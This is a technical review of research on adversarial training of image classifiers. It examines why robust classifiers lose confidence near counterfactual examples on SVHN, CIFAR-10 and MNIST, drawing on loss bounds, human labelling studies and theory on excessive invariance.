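The SVHN radii end at 0.4 because adversarial training collapsed at 0.5 and above. In one common form of collapse, the network's output stops depending on its input. A network that gives every image the same probabilities is perfectly robust, since no perturbation can change its output, and with ten classes its average loss need not exceed $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If relying on the shape of the digits early in training leads to a higher loss than this under attack, training can settle on a constant output.

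A rough calculation suggests that a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 could turn few of the house numbers into different digits, even though the digits are simple and many are faint. This may therefore be a less extreme case of the proposed mechanism than it appears. Suppose that turning one digit into another means changing 30 pixels, or 90 color values, each by an amount $c$. The L2 norm of that change is $c\sqrt{90} \approx 9.5c$, which reaches 0.5 when $c$ is about 0.05. Only digits that differ from their background by at most about 5% of the full brightness range could then be turned into other digits.

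Training can also collapse when a good solution exists but the procedure fails to find it. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that adversarial training with PGD could fail to converge on completely random labels, while another method, TRADES, did converge. TRADES trains on the clean image and adds a penalty when the network's output changes within the radius. Since networks could fit even random labels robustly, PGD training did not fail for lack of capacity.

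SVHN has real labels, so this does not explain the collapse that Yeats and colleagues saw. It does show that a collapse alone is poor evidence that the data make the task impossible. A simple test would be to train on SVHN at a radius of 0.5 with TRADES, or to increase the radius slowly from zero to 0.5. If either worked, the collapse would be due to the optimization and not to close counterfactual examples.

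### Other datasets, networks and training methods

The original result came from one network design and two sets of tiny images, so it could easily be peculiar to that setting. In the dissertation, Yeats therefore repeated the comparison of CE distance with correctness and confidence on STL10 and CelebA. On CIFAR-10 he also used ConvMixer, a network that cuts an image into small patches before processing it, and MART, a form of adversarial training that puts more weight on images to which the network gives a low probability for the true class. The chapter also covers classifiers' outputs on counterfactual examples from STL10 and CelebA. Yeats writes in the introduction that the study's trends persist across datasets and adversarial training algorithms.

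The introduction supports the claim that the pattern recurs in these cases, but it gives no correlations to show how strong the pattern is. The ConvMixer result makes it less likely that the pattern comes from the layers of a WideResNet. MART is not a fully independent test, because its training depends on the quantity under study, the probability the classifier gives an image's true class. The lower that probability, the more weight MART puts on keeping the output the same throughout the radius.

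CelebA could be the most informative of the four datasets. Its labels record attributes of a face, such as eyeglasses or blond hair. A classifier for a single attribute has only one other class, so the average distance to other classes equals the distance to the nearest one, and the mismatch between the hypothesis and the measured distance disappears. But an attribute like blond hair has no sharp boundary, so people will also be unsure about some photographs.

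STL10 images are 96 by 96 pixels and contain nine times as many numbers as CIFAR-10 images. Changing every number by the same amount therefore gives an L2 norm three times as large, so at full resolution neither radii nor CE distances are comparable with those on CIFAR-10. This does not affect the correlation within STL10, which does not depend on the unit of distance.

The original paper's first author produced all these extensions, and no other group appears to have published a replication of the measurement. More recently, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that robust classifiers improve when training uses either images from diffusion models or those models' internal representations, and improve further when it uses both. Generated images could weaken the pattern by giving the classifier more examples near the border between two classes,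 where it has most trouble. But the pattern could persist if the trouble comes from keeping the label fixed within the training radius, because extra images do not change that requirement. Measuring confidence against CE distance in classifiers trained this way would show which happens.

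## How adversarial training could force a classifier to ignore a meaningful feature

To explain why robust classifiers are less confident near counterfactual examples, Yeats and colleagues propose that those examples force the classifiers to become invariant to some semantic features. Spelled out for a photograph of a cat, the hypothesis is a chain of five steps:

1. A small change would turn the photograph into a picture that people call a dog.
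2. Adversarial training demands the answer "cat" throughout a region around the cat and "dog" throughout a region around the dog, and the two regions overlap.
3. A feature that separates the two pictures, say the shape of the ears, becomes costly to use, because an attacker can reverse it within the training radius.
4. Training lowers the loss by making the network rely less on the ears.
5. Without the ears, the network is unsure of some clean images and misclassifies others.

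The CE distances are relevant to step 1, and the classifiers' outputs are relevant to steps 4 and 5. Steps 2 and 3 are inferences, and the claim that training *forces* the loss of confidence depends on them.

### The conflict between two images

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, calculated the lowest loss that any classifier could reach under attack on a given set of images. They treated the images as points in a graph and connected two images of different classes if the regions of radius $\varepsilon$ around them overlapped. The smallest conflict has two images, one of class A and one of class B, a distance $d$ apart.

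Let $q_A$ be the lowest probability that the classifier gives class A anywhere in the region around image A, and $q_B$ the lowest that it gives class B anywhere around image B. If the regions share a point, class A has a probability of at least $q_A$ there, and class B has at least $q_B$. The probabilities at one point cannot add up to more than 1, so

$$q_A + q_B \le 1$$

If the two images have weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ that add up to 1, the adversarial training loss is

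$$-w_A \log q_A - w_B \log q_B$$

The loss falls as either probability rises, so at the minimum $q_B = 1 - q_A$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w_A/q_A = w_B/(1-q_A)$, so $q_A = w_A$ and $q_B = w_B$. With equal weights, both probabilities are 1/2 and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Without the conflict, the loss would be zero.

These are the worst probabilities within each region, and the classifier can do better than that on the clean image at the centre. Whether the clean images have to lose confidence depends on the distance:

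| Distance between the images | Points common to both regions | Best probability of class A on clean images A and B, equal weights | The same, weights 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $2\varepsilon$ | None | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |
| Between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ | Some, but neither clean image | 100% and 0% still possible | 100% and 0% still possible |
| $\varepsilon$ or less | Some, including both clean images | 50% and 50% | 75% and 75% |

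If the images are between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ apart, the classifier has to be less confident in the area halfway between them, but it can still be certain about each clean image. If they are $\varepsilon$ or less apart, it can't be certain about both clean images, because each lies inside the region around the other.

Weights of 3 to 1 could arise if three nearly identical pictures of cats lay close to a single picture of a dog. The classifier would then do best by giving "cat" a probability of 75% on all four pictures. This single conflict would make it both lose confidence on the cats and keep assigning the source label, "cat", to the dog.

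The classifier predicts "cat" with 75% confidence because of the logarithm in the loss. If training minimized only the expected number of errors, weights of 3 to 1 would make it optimal to predict "cat" with full confidence everywhere. The logarithm penalizes confident errors so heavily that 75% confidence gives a lower expected loss.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding et al., 2023) extends the graph to more than two classes. By the same reasoning as above, three equally weighted images of three classes, all within $\varepsilon$ of one another, each get a probability of 1/3 for their true class, and four get 1/4. This partly justifies relating confidence to the average CE distance, since several close classes lower confidence more than one does. But the first close class lowers it by 50 percentage points, the second by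 17 and the third by 8, so the distance to the nearest class should still matter most.

The derivation assumes that both images are in the training set, but Yeats and colleagues did not train the classifiers on the counterfactual examples. An image absent from training has a weight of zero, and when $w_B = 0$, the best value of $q_A$ is 1. A counterfactual example can therefore create this kind of conflict only if real training images of its class lie nearby.

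### Distances between real images

The distances on SVHN are a problem for step 2. Yeats and colleagues report that many SVHN counterfactual examples are at an L2 distance of about 1 from their originals. The largest training radius on SVHN was 0.4, so the regions around two images would overlap only if the images were at most 0.8 apart. At a distance of 1 the regions don't conflict, yet confidence still correlated with distance on this dataset. CE distance is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest class change, so some of these images may have a closer change that the generator missed. But that change would have to be no larger than 0.4 to force a loss of confidence on the clean image.

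Yeats and colleagues noticed that the radius at which training on SVHN collapsed, 0.5, is half of this common distance, and they suggest that the overlap made the labels too ambiguous to learn. The two-image calculation supports this only weakly. At a radius of 0.5, regions whose centres are 1 apart touch at a single point. Even a full conflict between two equally weighted images raises the loss only to 0.69. A network that gives all ten digits the same probability has a loss of 2.30, so the conflict alone does not make that constant output the best solution.

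As for real neighbours, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close training images of different classes come to each other. They used the L-infinity norm and four datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs in a few broad classes):

| Dataset | Usual training radius | Distance at which regions begin to overlap | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
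|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one image that is mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet also has a handful of such exceptions. Otherwise, no two regions overlap in any of the four training sets.

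Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to perturbations of size $r$ if different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest. A training image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. A perturbation of size $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the image is still at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from the others. The answer therefore stays correct, except possibly in an exact tie.

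Ordinary adversarial training can come close to this on training images. Yang's 2022 dissertation, *A Principled Approach to Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports a network adversarially trained at the usual L-infinity radius that reached 99.84% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 training images and about 93% on the same images under attack. Its accuracy on test images was 83.5% clean and 43.5% under attack. At this radius, adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on clean training images, which is where Yeats and colleagues say the loss begins. They used small networks and L2 radii of up to 2, so both results can be right.

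The change of norm also leaves a gap in the objection. An L-infinity distance of 0.212 guarantees only that the L2 distance is at least 0.212, since the two images might differ in a single number, but real photographs differ almost everywhere. At an L2 radius of 2, two CIFAR-10 images conflict if they are at most 4 apart, which is a typical difference of at most 0.072 in each of the 3,072 numbers. At the SVHN radius of 0.4, the typical difference would have to be below 0.015. Few pairs of unrelated pictures match that closely, although a plane and a bird against the same uniform sky might. Measuring the L2 distances between the training images would show how many such pairs there are.

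Bhagoji et al. and Dai et al. compared the loss of real networks with the lowest loss that the overlaps allow. In both studies, adversarial training failed to reach that minimum. The gap grew at larger radii in Bhagoji et al.'s two-class problems, and Dai et al. found a much larger gap with more classes. Much of the loss under attack is therefore not due to overlapping regions.

### Features that many images share

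A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a network applies the same features to every image rather than comparing an input with each training image in turn. Relying on a feature can then increase the loss during adversarial training because an attacker can reverse that feature in a large share of images, even if no two training images have overlapping regions.

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues shows how this could work. Suppose it has one strong feature, $x_1$, that is right 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones with $\eta = 0.04$. In the direction of the true class, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is right more than 99.99% of the time. After an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.08, the average is almost always wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, minimizing the ordinary loss gives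 an accuracy above 99% on clean examples and below 1% under attack, while minimizing the adversarial loss gives 95% on both.

The robust classifier reaches 95% accuracy by relying on $x_1$ and ignoring the weak features. It therefore misclassifies the 5% of clean examples whose $x_1$ indicates the wrong class, even though their weak features identify the correct class with near certainty.

The task even contains counterfactual examples, if we define an example's class as the most probable one rather than the one a human would choose. For a typical example with a correct $x_1$, the odds are about $e^{35}$ to 1 in favour of its class before the attack and about $e^{29}$ to 1 against it afterwards. Adversarial training still uses the original label, even though that class is no longer the most probable.

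Yang and colleagues object that image datasets are not like this task. The task's two classes are not separated, because a normal distribution has no outer limit and $x_1$ is sometimes wrong. But a training set drawn from the task would easily pass the test of separation that Yang and colleagues apply to images. Among 50,000 examples, even the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while regions of radius 0.08 overlap only at distances up to 0.16. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for the training set, although the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues rules one out for new examples. Separation between the images in a dataset thus cannot show that accuracy and robustness are compatible for the underlying classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion extends to the whole distribution only if the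 data represent it well.

The shared-feature reply works less well for training images. A sufficiently large network could memorize the 5% of exceptions and classify them robustly too, as the nearest-class construction does. The reply can explain errors on clean training images only if the network lacks the capacity to do this or training stops first, so the hypothesis relies partly on one of its rivals.

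The task also reproduces the measured pattern only weakly. In the example above, shifting every weak feature by 0.044 is typically enough to make the other class more probable if $x_1$ is right, compared with 0.036 if $x_1$ is wrong. The misclassified examples are therefore somewhat closer to a class change, as on CIFAR-10. But this distance would account for less than 3% of the variance in the true class's probability, whereas Yeats and colleagues found 39% for confidence on CIFAR-10. The correlation is weak because every example loses about the same amount of evidence when the classifier ignores the weak features. A strong correlation requires a feature that matters much more for some images than for others.

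Photographs may well have such features. Suppose the shape of the ears is easy to reverse in most pictures of cats, and adversarial training has made the network ignore it. A cat that differs from a dog only in its ears has a close counterfactual example, and the network now has nothing left to identify it by. A cat that also has a distinctive face and body would need a larger change to become a dog, and the network can still recognise it. This version of the hypothesis could explain the SVHN correlation, because it doesn't require overlap at the particular image that loses confidence. However, it no longer predicts the distance at which confidence should start to fall, so it is harder to refute.

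There is some direct evidence that adversarial training drops features that reduce robustness. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST and found that the standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the class, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As they added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

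*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct the features. Thirty features took values up to 6, and the other 70 only up to 0.2. The attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input's L2 norm, which is several times the largest value of a weak feature. The networks were trained at four settings that varied how rarely the features were active. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them. Elimadi explains, as in step 3, that a feature the attacker can corrupt adds to the loss, and that dropping the feature removes this added loss.

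However, dropping the weak features added little error in this experiment. Reconstruction error grows with the square of a feature's size, so a strong feature mattered 900 times as much as a weak one. A classifier may perform notably worse whether it keeps or drops a feature that separates cats from dogs, and Elimadi's experiment did not test that case.

### Whether non-robust features can be meaningful

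Yeats and colleagues conclude that non-robust and semantic features overlap significantly. The definition of a non-robust feature allows this, because it does not exclude features that people can see. The usual assumption, though, is that the two overlap little. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), for example, describes non-robust features as generally unrecognisable to people and attributes this to their brittleness.

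The small size of a counterfactual change does not by itself make a semantic feature non-robust, because the definition averages over the whole dataset. Take a feature that is +1 or −1 and always matches the true class on clean images. If an attacker can reverse it within the training radius on a share $s$ of the images, its average agreement with the class under attack is

$$(1-s) - s = 1 - 2s$$

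This stays positive until $s$ reaches one half, so about half of the images would need a counterfactual example within the training radius. That is unlikely on SVHN, where many counterfactual examples are at a distance of about 1 and the radius is at most 0.4. It is more plausible on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2. If it is true there, the overlap follows from the definition alone, because a feature that always tracks the true class must change when the true class does. The claim then depends on whether people see a new class after such small changes, and there is some human evidence that they do.

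The unchanged source label is weaker evidence for the overlap than it appears. A classifier trained with a radius of 0.4 that ignores a change of size 1 may be ignoring a feature that is robust at that radius. This would be excessive invariance, but it would not make the feature non-robust.

Results on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, suggest that adversarial training can also cause errors on images that have no close counterfactual examples. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard and a robust network of the same design on 50,000 clean validation images. The robust network, trained with an L2 radius of 1, misclassified 5,002 images that the standard one got right. An ImageNet input has about 150,000 numbers, so a perturbation of this size, spread evenly, changes each by less than one step of the usual 256-step brightness scale.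 A perturbation concentrated in one spot could alter a small detail, but it could hardly change the true class of many photographs.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the fine detail from those 5,002 images, and the standard network's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 23.7%. They conclude that its predictions had relied on high-frequency shortcuts, which are patterns that vary over a few pixels. Accuracy fell only to 85.1% on images that both networks got right, but the filter used on those images was milder, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Fine detail such as whiskers and feathers can also be meaningful. The small radius is therefore better evidence than the filtering that something other than close counterfactual examples caused these errors.

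Dropping non-robust features also helps on some images. The robust network was right and the standard one wrong on another 2,140 images, and removing fine detail corrected the standard network on up to 31.8% of them. Any two networks would each get some images right that the other gets wrong, so the net loss of 5.7 percentage points better measures how much robustness reduces accuracy than the 10% of images that only the standard network got right.

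For smaller images, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* roughly indicates the radius at which features of the data become vulnerable. The study looked for perturbations that also change the predictions of other networks with the same training, and so probably alter a feature of the data rather than exploit a flaw in one network. The average L2 size needed on CIFAR-10 was 0.38 for standard networks and 1.61 for robust ones, and on SVHN it was 0.65 and 1.03. A training radius of 2 on CIFAR-10 is therefore large enough to put even the features of robust networks at risk, which fits step 3. But networks can share features that people do not see, so these distances do not show that the features are semantic.

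The same study's "adversarial bugs", the blind spots of a single network, are compatible with the hypothesis. They help to explain why standard networks are so fragile, but the errors that robust networks make on clean images must have another cause. A bug contains no information about the class, so removing it need not lower accuracy on clean images. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to tolerate changes in its weights, reduced the share of bug-like cases among successful attacks of size 1/255 from 64% to 28%, and earlier work had found that it did not lower clean accuracy.

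*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers an account that competes more directly with the hypothesis. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them partly overlapping directions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 400 unrelated features. Raising each of those features by 0.05 is a change with an L2 norm of 1, and it adds $400 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 2$ to "dog". Pushing the dog feature directly by the same distance would add only 1. On this account, a perturbation may consist of very small changes to meaningful features and still look like noise. Such a perturbation does not turn the picture into a dog, so it does not support the claim that adversarial training has to suppress real class changes.

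In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They had only indirect evidence for a full-sized image network, where the internal activity of robust versions was easier to break down into separate features. They could not manipulate superposition in that network, so how much it contributes to real adversarial examples is unknown.

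If robustness does require less superposition, a network of a given size can represent fewer features. It might then drop the shape of the ears even if no cat image in the training set lies close to a dog image. Elimadi found that the features dropped were the ones an attacker could most easily corrupt, which brings this account closer to step 3. But if limited capacity is the problem, adding neurons should allow a robust classifier to keep the ears, whereas no increase in size can resolve a conflict between two training images that lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

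## Whether small changes to an image can alter its true class

Adversarial training can force a classifier to ignore a real change of class only if changes to an image near the size of the training radius can alter its true class. Several experiments with human judges show that they can. The evidence that robust classifiers then ignore these changes comes mostly from handwritten digits.

### Larger photographs

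Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested how much a photograph has to change before people see something else in it. They used ImageNet photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, birds and crabs. They perturbed each photograph with PGD, following the gradient of a guide network either away from the true class or towards one of the other eight. They then showed each image for a fifth of a second to people online, 119 in total, and asked them to pick one of the nine classes.

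When a standard network guided the search, perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 30 had almost no effect on people's answers. Perturbations of norm 30 changed about 90% of the answers when the search used a robust network of the same design with a training radius of 3. If the perturbation was aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target class, up to the same norm, had no effect. Viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the brief exposure does not explain the result.

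A perturbation of norm 30 is small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is typically about 130, and random noise of that norm does not mislead people. But it is ten times the guide's training radius of 3. People chose the target class more than 10% of the time only once the perturbation's norm reached about 9, so few of the class changes that this search found on ImageNet can lie within the training radius.

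These figures do not apply directly to CIFAR-10, whose images contain 3,072 numbers instead of ImageNet's 150,528. A change with a norm of 30, spread evenly across an ImageNet image, alters each number by 0.077. The same change to each number in a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of 4.3. Similarly, a norm of 9 on ImageNet converts to 1.3 on CIFAR-10. Yeats and colleagues used a training radius of at most 2 on CIFAR-10, which falls between the two converted norms. This conversion is only a rough guide, since people may judge tiny images differently.

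*L-WISE* (2024) uses the same technique to make images easier for human learners to classify. It calls the added features "hallucinations" because they don't come from the photographed scene. They still count toward the class of a counterfactual example, which depends on what people see in the picture.

Gaziv and colleagues could not have found excessive invariance, because their search followed the guide's gradient and so found only changes that the guide responds to. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to change people's answers as often as they changed the robust networks' answers. On these images the robust networks were too sensitive rather than too invariant, and they had evidently kept many features that people use.

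### CIFAR-10

The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues is closer to the setting of Yeats and colleagues. It used CIFAR-10 and limited each perturbation to an L-infinity norm of 8/255, so the L2 norm was at most 1.74, within an L2 training radius of 2.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked test images no longer fit their original label. Their three human judges correctly classified, on average, 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the classifier. The estimate assumes that the judges would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, which gives an overall accuracy of 90.46%.

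The judges would probably have made about a third of these errors without the attack. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which puts their clean-image accuracy at roughly 85% to 89%.

An image that has only become unclear is not a counterfactual example, because it has no new class. Most of the human judges agreed with the classifier's wrong answer on only about 280 images, just under 3% of the test set. The share of images whose true class can change within the limit could be much higher, because the attack was designed only to fool one classifier, not to produce a convincing new object.

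The assumption about the other 7,371 images matters for the hypothesis because the classifier kept its correct answer on them under attack. Any whose true class had changed would be cases of excessive invariance. Nobody judged these images, so the study shows that class changes exist within the radius, but not how often robust classifiers miss them.

Attacks used in adversarial training can also alter an image's true class. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse after the ten-step PGD attack they use in training, and people could take the result for a dog or a horse. Adversarial training still labels it "horse". This suggests how a counterfactual example could affect a network even though it is not in the training set. The attack creates a similar image and keeps the old label, so the network could learn to rely less on dog-like features, even in images of real dogs. But this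 is a single example, and nobody has counted how often it happens.

More recent human evidence is informal or addresses other questions. Fort (2025) attacked a classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, within the same limit of 8/255 in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. A lecture audience saw two of the attacked images with a short list of possible classes. Like the classifier, most people took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, but two selected images are weak evidence of how common such changes are.

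Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that slight perturbations can affect people's perception too. That effect may be far too weak to change an image's true class. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey in which 330 people judged whether an image had been perturbed by up to 8/255, rather than what it showed.

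The 2026 study by Reznik and colleagues collected 10,080 judgements, ten for each image. On images designed to make the classifiers disagree, the robust classifiers' accuracy stayed at chance even when all ten people agreed on the class. But a generator produced the images, with no limit on their distance from a real photograph, so these errors are not evidence of excessive invariance within the training radius. There appears to be no larger study in which people classified CIFAR-10 or SVHN images after small changes.

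### Why no single radius is right

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied excessive invariance directly. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer for an image $x$ and $\mathcal{O}(x)$ the class that people give it. Starting from an image that the classifier gets right, they look for an altered image $x^*$ with

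$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

People must also recognise $x^*$ as a member of some class, so an unrecognisable smudge does not count. The distance limit excludes trivial cases. Without it, any ordinary 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would count as an "altered" version of every 8.

A small change to an image $x$ can alter its true class because the usual norms do not match human judgement. A norm would match if every image of the same class as $x$ were closer to $x$ than any image of another class. In a counterexample from ImageNet by Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by an L2 norm of 19, while random noise of the same norm leaves the bird plainly visible.

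No training radius handles both changes correctly. With a radius below 19, training doesn't cover harmless perturbations as large as the noise, though the classifier may still label the noisy image correctly. With a radius above 19, training rewards the classifier for labeling a picture of a pineapple "goldfinch".

A distance measure that perfectly matched human judgement would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as the classification task. With such a measure, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every image, because the nearest example would always have the right class.

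### Digits that change class

To test robust classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, which was then the only dataset on which classifiers withstood large perturbations. They altered 100 test digits under each limit, without consulting the classifiers they wanted to test:

1. Take training digits of other classes and rotate, shift, shear and resize them within limits that leave their class intact.
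2. Find the resulting digit that is closest to the original image.
3. To limit the number of changed pixels, group the pixels that differ into clusters and copy only the clusters that the new digit needs. An image generator rates the candidates.
4. To limit the L-infinity norm instead, choose a suitable target class and move every pixel of the original towards the closest digit of that class by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

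One member of the team also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as changing the class if at least 70% of the judges agreed on the same new digit.

| Limit on the change | Method | Digits that people assigned to a new class |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (26 on average in successful cases) | Automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
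| L-infinity 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

At a perturbation size of 0.4, the person editing images by hand changed the true class far more often than the automated method did. Automated searches for counterfactual examples may therefore greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest one.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often classifiers gave the new class on the successful examples. All three classifiers below were right on 99% of clean digits:

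| Classifier | Few pixels changed | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Robust, L-infinity radius 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Robust, L2 radius 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The robust classifiers did worse than the standard one in every column. The standard classifier also missed many of the new digits, so adversarial training is not the only cause of the errors. The 0.3 column may be based on only a few dozen images. The networks also differed in design, but Tramèr and colleagues separately trained networks of a single design with L-infinity radii from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the radius grew.

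This is firmer evidence of excessive invariance than the shares of retained labels that Yeats and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, because people confirmed the new classes. Every classifier was also tested on the same altered digits and classified nearly all the clean digits correctly, so the comparison does not drop harder images as the radius grows.

The invariance also extended beyond the training radius. A network trained with a radius of 0.2 missed more class changes of size at least 0.3 than a standard network did. Protection against ordinary attacks did not extend as far. A network trained with a radius of 0.3 classified 92% of digits correctly under attacks of size 0.3, but only 7% under attacks of size 0.4. If invariance extends similarly in SVHN classifiers, that could explain why those trained with a radius of at most 0.4 keep the source label on counterfactual examples at a distance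 of about 1.

However, changing 26 pixels by half to all of the brightness range gives an L2 norm of about 2.5 to 5, far above the SVHN radii. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so turning one digit into another takes a larger change than it does for a faint house number.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified classifier. It labels at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly, with a mathematical proof that no L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4 can change its answer on them. On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it matched the human label 12% of the time.

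These agreement rates are what one would expect from a classifier that recognises none of the new digits. People saw a new class in 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so such a classifier would agree with them on only the remaining 63% and 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier keeps the original label even when the change to the image has made that label wrong.

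### Overly robust features

These robust classifiers were right on 99% of clean digits, even though they ignore real changes of class. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with overly robust features, which predict the class well within a dataset and resist large perturbations but do not determine the class outside it. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, but an 8 written in thin strokes is still an 8 despite having fewer bright pixels.

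Their artificial task has two classes, $z = +1$ and $z = -1$. The feature $x_1 = z/2$ defines the true class, and a second feature, $x_2$, is either $+1$ or $-1$ and equals $z$ with probability

$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{2}$$

In the real world, $k$ is large. With $k = 100$, $x_2$ matches the class 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the class. But people who assemble a dataset leave out unusual cases, which lowers $k$ to slightly more than 1. With $k = 1.1$, $x_2$ matches the class 95.5% of the time.

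Within an L-infinity radius of 0.99, an attacker can reverse the sign of $x_1$, which is only 0.5 away from zero, but not that of $x_2$. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is about 95.5% accurate on the dataset, with or without an attack, apart from a small labelling error in the full model. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ has zero accuracy under attack because the benchmark keeps the old label after the true class has changed. Adversarial training at this radius thus favours the feature that does not define the class. Judged by the true class, the classifier that uses $x_2$ can always be fooled, since an attacker can reverse $x_1$ and change the true class without changing the classifier's output.

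This account does not require any two images in the dataset to be close together. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.737 between the classes, yet people see a different digit after L-infinity changes of only 0.3 or 0.4. This is direct evidence against using such gaps to reject the hypothesis of Yeats and colleagues.

But a classifier that relies on overly robust features need not lose confidence on clean images. It can ignore a cat's ears and still be sure of clean cats if another feature, such as a typical background, predicts the class well enough. In the artificial task, the classifier that uses $x_2$ can be 95.5% confident on every clean image. For the hypothesis to explain the loss of confidence on CIFAR-10, some images must lack a good substitute for the ignored features. This is plausible because CIFAR-10 photographs vary more than centred digits do.

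None of these human studies measured classifiers' confidence on the clean originals, so they cannot show whether excessive invariance and low confidence affect the same images. Tramèr and colleagues published their altered digits with the human labels, so this would be easy to test on MNIST, although confidence may vary little on that dataset.

They also tried to remove overly robust features by letting the attacker rotate and shift each digit before perturbing it. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than a standard one. With this attacker, training at a radius of 0.25 or more converged only if they first trained at 0.2 and then raised the radius in steps. This makes it more plausible that the collapse on SVHN was also an optimization problem.

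### How overlap between classes limits robust accuracy

Some theoretical work studies how accurate any classifier can be under attack, given how close the classes are. Suppose images are points on a line, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 1 to 2. A boundary at 1 classifies every clean point correctly, but an attacker who can move each point by up to 0.1 can push any point between 0.9 and 1.1 across it. These points make up 10% of the data, so accuracy under attack is at most 90%, and moving the boundary does not help.

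Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculated upper limits on certified robust accuracy for real datasets. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach, and it comes from the overlap between classes. Zhang and Sun model the robustness requirement as blurring the data by spreading each image's label over the region within a given radius of it. This increases the overlap and so raises the Bayes error. For CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity radius of 2/255, they conclude that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy. The best certified result they cite is 62.84%.

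The figure depends on how they estimated each class's distribution. They used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each known image and adds up the bumps. The known images are extremely sparse in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the width of the bumps largely determines how much the estimated distributions overlap.

The estimated limit of 67.49% accuracy at radius 2/255 is probably too low. The best classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues was right on 73.71% of test images under a strong attack at 8/255, four times that radius. The attack may have missed some successful perturbations, but it is unlikely to have missed so many that the classifier's true accuracy at 2/255 is below the estimated limit.

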